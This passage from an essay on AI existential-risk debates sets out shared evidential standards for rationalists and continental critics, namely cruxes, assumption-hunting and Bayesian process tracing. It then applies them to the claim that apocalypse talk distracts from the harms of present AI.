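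The project did clarify the dispute. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100, and they gave similar chances, 40 and 30 percent, to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within a thousand years. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about evidence. The worried group gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help with forecasting. People who all state credences can therefore still lack a shared standard for judging theoretical arguments.

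This standard would require more change from a continental critic than from a forecaster, since critics rarely make predictions with dates. Writers who expect AI to hide its goals until it can win would also have to change, by naming a result in the next few years that would reassure them.

### Assumptions that nobody stated

The first two procedures begin with claims that somebody has made or can be asked to make, but continental critics often care more about what a whole field takes for granted. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for such assumptions in academic writing on existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they searched two large scholarly databases, found 233 items, and kept 81 after removing duplicates and irrelevant papers. At least two of the three read each paper, using a shared list of questions about how it defined AI and risk, how it treated time and probability, and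 which social and material conditions it discussed.

The reviewers found that many papers present AI as a competitor that overtakes humans. A considerable number link the loss of control to consciousness or self-awareness without explaining how a machine would acquire either. Estimates of probabilities and dates are very common, and the reviewers argue that these numbers make authors look like experts on the future. Almost none of the papers discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, politics and the ownership of data centres. The reviewers' checklist, based on these findings, includes whether a paper switches from "AI" to "AGI" without saying so and whether its authors have a financial or political interest in the subject.

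Anyone can use this checklist, and a rationalist could learn from it. Bostrom's and Carlsmith's arguments don't require a conscious machine, so a paper that makes consciousness the turning point weakens its own case. But Bareis and colleagues mostly use words like "many" and "a considerable proportion" to describe how common an assumption is, so their findings are hard to check without rereading the papers. Their databases also exclude the blogs and preprints where much of the rationalist argument appears. They acknowledge that they missed some of the field, but the missing views they mention are those of critics.

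They conclude that the futures in these papers are "wishful worries" rather than plausible ones. To support that conclusion, the critic has to show both that a factor is missing and that including it would change the result, as with formal models. One of the 81 papers, by Thorstad, does this by arguing that physical limits on hardware would slow AI down.

The reviewers write that Marc Andreessen's ties to the US vice president helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. Andreessen opposes slowing AI down, so the reviewers seem to assume that he and people worried about existential risk belong to a single camp. Brennan criticised Gebru and Torres for the same assumption.

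*Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (Hecker, 2018), a Cambridge doctoral thesis in politics, examines the field's deeper assumptions by reading it alongside Heidegger and two of his students, Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders, who both wrote about nuclear weapons. The thesis argues that existential risk researchers treat the future as a problem of technical optimisation, so they see even natural disasters as failures of knowledge. One of its examples comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who concludes that ignorance killed the people who once froze to death on top of the materials for a fire. By the same reasoning, a researcher can see an asteroid strike as a failure to build a rocket in time.

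Hecker criticizes existential risk research but also finds that its researchers can justify the drive for technical control by a desire to survive, whereas some of Heidegger's readers trace that drive to a wish to remake the world. Hecker also acknowledges where Heidegger fails. Heidegger thought that practical action within the technological way of seeing could only make the danger worse, which gives no help to anyone trying to prevent a nuclear war. In a 1950 lecture he asked what people's anxiety about the hydrogen bomb was still waiting for, "if the terrible has already happened". Hecker therefore turns to Arendt and Anders, who accepted much of Heidegger's criticism of technology but also wanted humanity to survive.

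Anders argued that people can now do far more than they can imagine or feel. Yudkowsky made a similar observation in 2008 in his own vocabulary, using evidence from psychology that included studies in which people offered about as much money to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. A psychologist could test whether a story, a number or a philosophical essay best helps people grasp the difference between a disaster that kills a million people and one that kills everyone.

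If rationalists accept this third standard, they have to admit that a choice of terms can be faulty even when every sentence written in those terms is true. Critics who accept the standard have to give up the idea that exposing an assumption refutes it, and let others examine the assumptions in their own work.

### History in decibels

Many claims in continental critique are about why something happened. Political scientists use *process tracing* to work out the causes of a particular event from detailed evidence such as interviews, minutes and the order of decisions. Tasha Fairfield, a political scientist, and Andrew Charman, a physicist, have developed a version based on probability. A researcher states at least two rival explanations and estimates a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence.

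Fairfield and Charman express the ratios in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. Evidence that is twice as likely under one explanation as under its rival counts for 3 decibels, ten times as likely for 10, and a thousand times as likely for 30. Researchers can then add decibels instead of multiplying ratios. Two independent findings of 3 and 10 decibels total 13, a ratio of 20 to 1.

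In a 2017 paper, they applied this to the question of why Chile's right-wing opposition agreed in 2005 to abolish a tax benefit for wealthy investors. They concluded that the evidence strongly favoured the explanation that a presidential campaign about inequality had made the benefit too embarrassing to defend. They also warned that nobody can specify such probabilities without ambiguity. In their view, the figures are most useful for showing where two scholars disagree. For example, one scholar may think a minister's remark is ten times as likely under one explanation as under its rival, while the other scholar thinks it equally likely under both.

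Sherry Zaks, another political scientist, argued in 2021 that the method, in its current state, introduces more bias than it corrects. She objects, among other things, that it requires mutually exclusive explanations, although several causes often work together. Fairfield and Charman answer that a researcher can state a combination of causes as a further hypothesis. This is logically correct but soon becomes unwieldy, because four possible causes have 15 combinations, even before considering how much each contributed. A historian who already favours one explanation may also estimate the probabilities to suit it, and stating the result in decibels will then make that preference look like a measurement.

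A critic who accepts this standard has to test a persuasive story against a rival explanation. Pasquinelli, for example, would have to say what he would expect to find in Frank Rosenblatt's papers if biology had influenced the early neural network more than the automation of labour had, and then look for it. Rationalists would have to spend much longer in archives and accept that their numbers are only as good as their knowledge of the period. They may overlook these demands because they already like likelihood ratios.

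### Whether there can be an umpire

One possible objection is that none of these procedures is neutral. R. J. Snell makes the general case in *Ethics Won’t Save Us From AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024), arguing against Brendan McCord, a technology entrepreneur who wants reason to umpire between people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up. Snell replies that someone who understands only the physics of a moving ball could not umpire a match, because that also takes knowledge of what the game is for. Likewise, he argues, logic and calculation can find the means to a goal but cannot choose the goal. In his view, people learn what is worth pursuing from a tradition, and nobody reasons from outside all traditions.

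Snell is writing more about ethics than evidence, but the argument applies to all four procedures. Numbered premises suit people who think claims can be judged one at a time. Cruxes suit people who think in terms of dated events, and measuring evidence in decibels suits people who already reason with probabilities. Searching for hidden assumptions comes most naturally to people who already expect to find them.

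The best reply is that all this is true, but a standard can be shared without being neutral. Two players can disagree about why tennis is worth playing and still agree that a ball was out. Lee and Hui have very different ideas about machines, but either can check a quotation from Kant. Alasdair MacIntyre, one of the philosophers Snell relies on, also thought that people in one tradition could judge another without a neutral arbiter. He argued that a tradition can fail by its own standards, and that its rivals can sometimes explain the failure better than its members can.

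A critic can therefore begin with standards that rationalists already accept. Rationalists value correcting errors, but in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent check of its central claim. Rationalists can likewise ask people who study hidden interests to declare their own interests.

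Snell prefers the Aristotelian tradition, concedes that many people find it unpersuasive, and says that this poses no challenge to the argument. That position is consistent, but Snell does not say in the New Atlantis essay what kind of failure would challenge the tradition. Snell's argument about goals is stronger, because people who agree on the facts may still disagree about what to pursue, and a shared standard of evidence cannot settle that disagreement.

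### One claim through all four

Critics of existential risk research often say something like "talk of AI apocalypse hides what present AI does to people". "Hides" can mean several things, so the first step is to divide the claim into parts.

| Part of the claim | Type | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Present AI systems harm people | Fact | Records showing few errors, injuries or badly treated workers |
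| 2. Talk of apocalypse draws attention away from those harms | Cause | Attention to them holds up where such talk increases |
| 3. The vocabulary of existential risk makes some harms harder to notice | Cause and definition | People who learn the vocabulary notice as many harms as before |
| 4. Companies encourage the talk to avoid rules on their present products | Cause | Company records that show other reasons |
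| 5. These losses outweigh whatever the talk achieves | Value | No observation by itself |

Hardly anyone disputes the first part, and the Distraction Argument covers the second and some of the fourth. Swoboda and colleagues point out that attention to present harms has not fallen, but it might have risen faster without the talk of catastrophe. Experiments can address that problem. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three, with 10,800 participants who read different kinds of headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. That counts against the second part as a claim about readers, but it does not show how legislators or newspaper editors divide their time.

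A crux could test the claim about legislators. Over the next two years, will US states that debate a bill on AI catastrophe pass fewer laws on present harms than similar states that don't? Suppose a critic's credence in the second part is 70 percent, and would move to 85 percent after a yes or 55 percent after a no. A defender of existential risk research starts at 20 percent, and would move to 48 percent after a yes or 13 percent after a no. The 50-point gap between them would shrink to 37 points after a yes and 42 after a no. These figures are invented, but a question about laws passed in the next two years could plausibly do much better than the cruxes about 2100. Finding states that are similar enough would be hard, since a state like California, with many AI companies, has reasons to pass both kinds of law.

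The third part calls for a search for hidden assumptions. Under Bostrom's definition, the mistreatment of workers who label data for AI companies is not an existential risk, however many workers there are, unless it threatens humanity's whole future. Someone who uses existential risk to decide which AI problem comes first has therefore ranked these workers low before looking at any evidence about them. This choice of priorities is not a hidden assumption if the person states it openly. A researcher could test whether the vocabulary also affects what people notice by giving one group an essay on extinction and another an essay on something else, then asking both to list everyone a new chatbot might harm.

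The same search turns up assumptions in the critic's claim. It assumes that attention to one subject reduces attention to another, although a frightening subject might attract more attention to AI in general. It also leaves open what counts as something AI "does to people". Anders described a shame people feel when they compare themselves with their own flawless machines. If he was right, present AI may be harming people in a way that neither a register of injuries nor an estimate of extinction risk would include.

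Process tracing suits the fourth part. OpenAI's Sam Altman signed a public statement about the risk of extinction in 2023, and the following year his company opposed the California bill on catastrophic risk. One explanation is that the company's leaders talk about extinction to avoid rules, and another is that they are sincerely worried. If a critic thinks the company's opposition had a 90 percent chance under the first explanation and a 45 percent chance under the second, the ratio is two to one, or 3 decibels of evidence for the first. A defender might reply that a company trying to divert attention from its present products would have welcomed a law about future ones, which would reverse the ratio. The two can then argue about how likely the opposition was under the first explanation.

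A memo advising executives to mention extinction whenever someone asks about bias would be better evidence. Suppose the chance of finding such a memo were 10 percent under the first explanation and 0.1 percent under the second. Finding it would count 20 decibels in favour of the first explanation, while searching and finding nothing would count less than half a decibel against it. Zaks's objection also applies here, because executives may sincerely fear extinction and still be glad that talking about it distracts reporters from other questions.

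The fifth part would remain even if everyone agreed on the other four. Suppose a campaign about extinction delays legal protection for 100,000 data workers by six months and lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, that reduction would save 8,000 lives on average. One person will think this clearly justifies the delay. Another will say that the workers are owed protection now, and that a tiny change in a probability does not remove that obligation. They can still argue, for instance by asking each other whether they would say the same about a campaign on pandemics, but more evidence about AI would not settle their disagreement.
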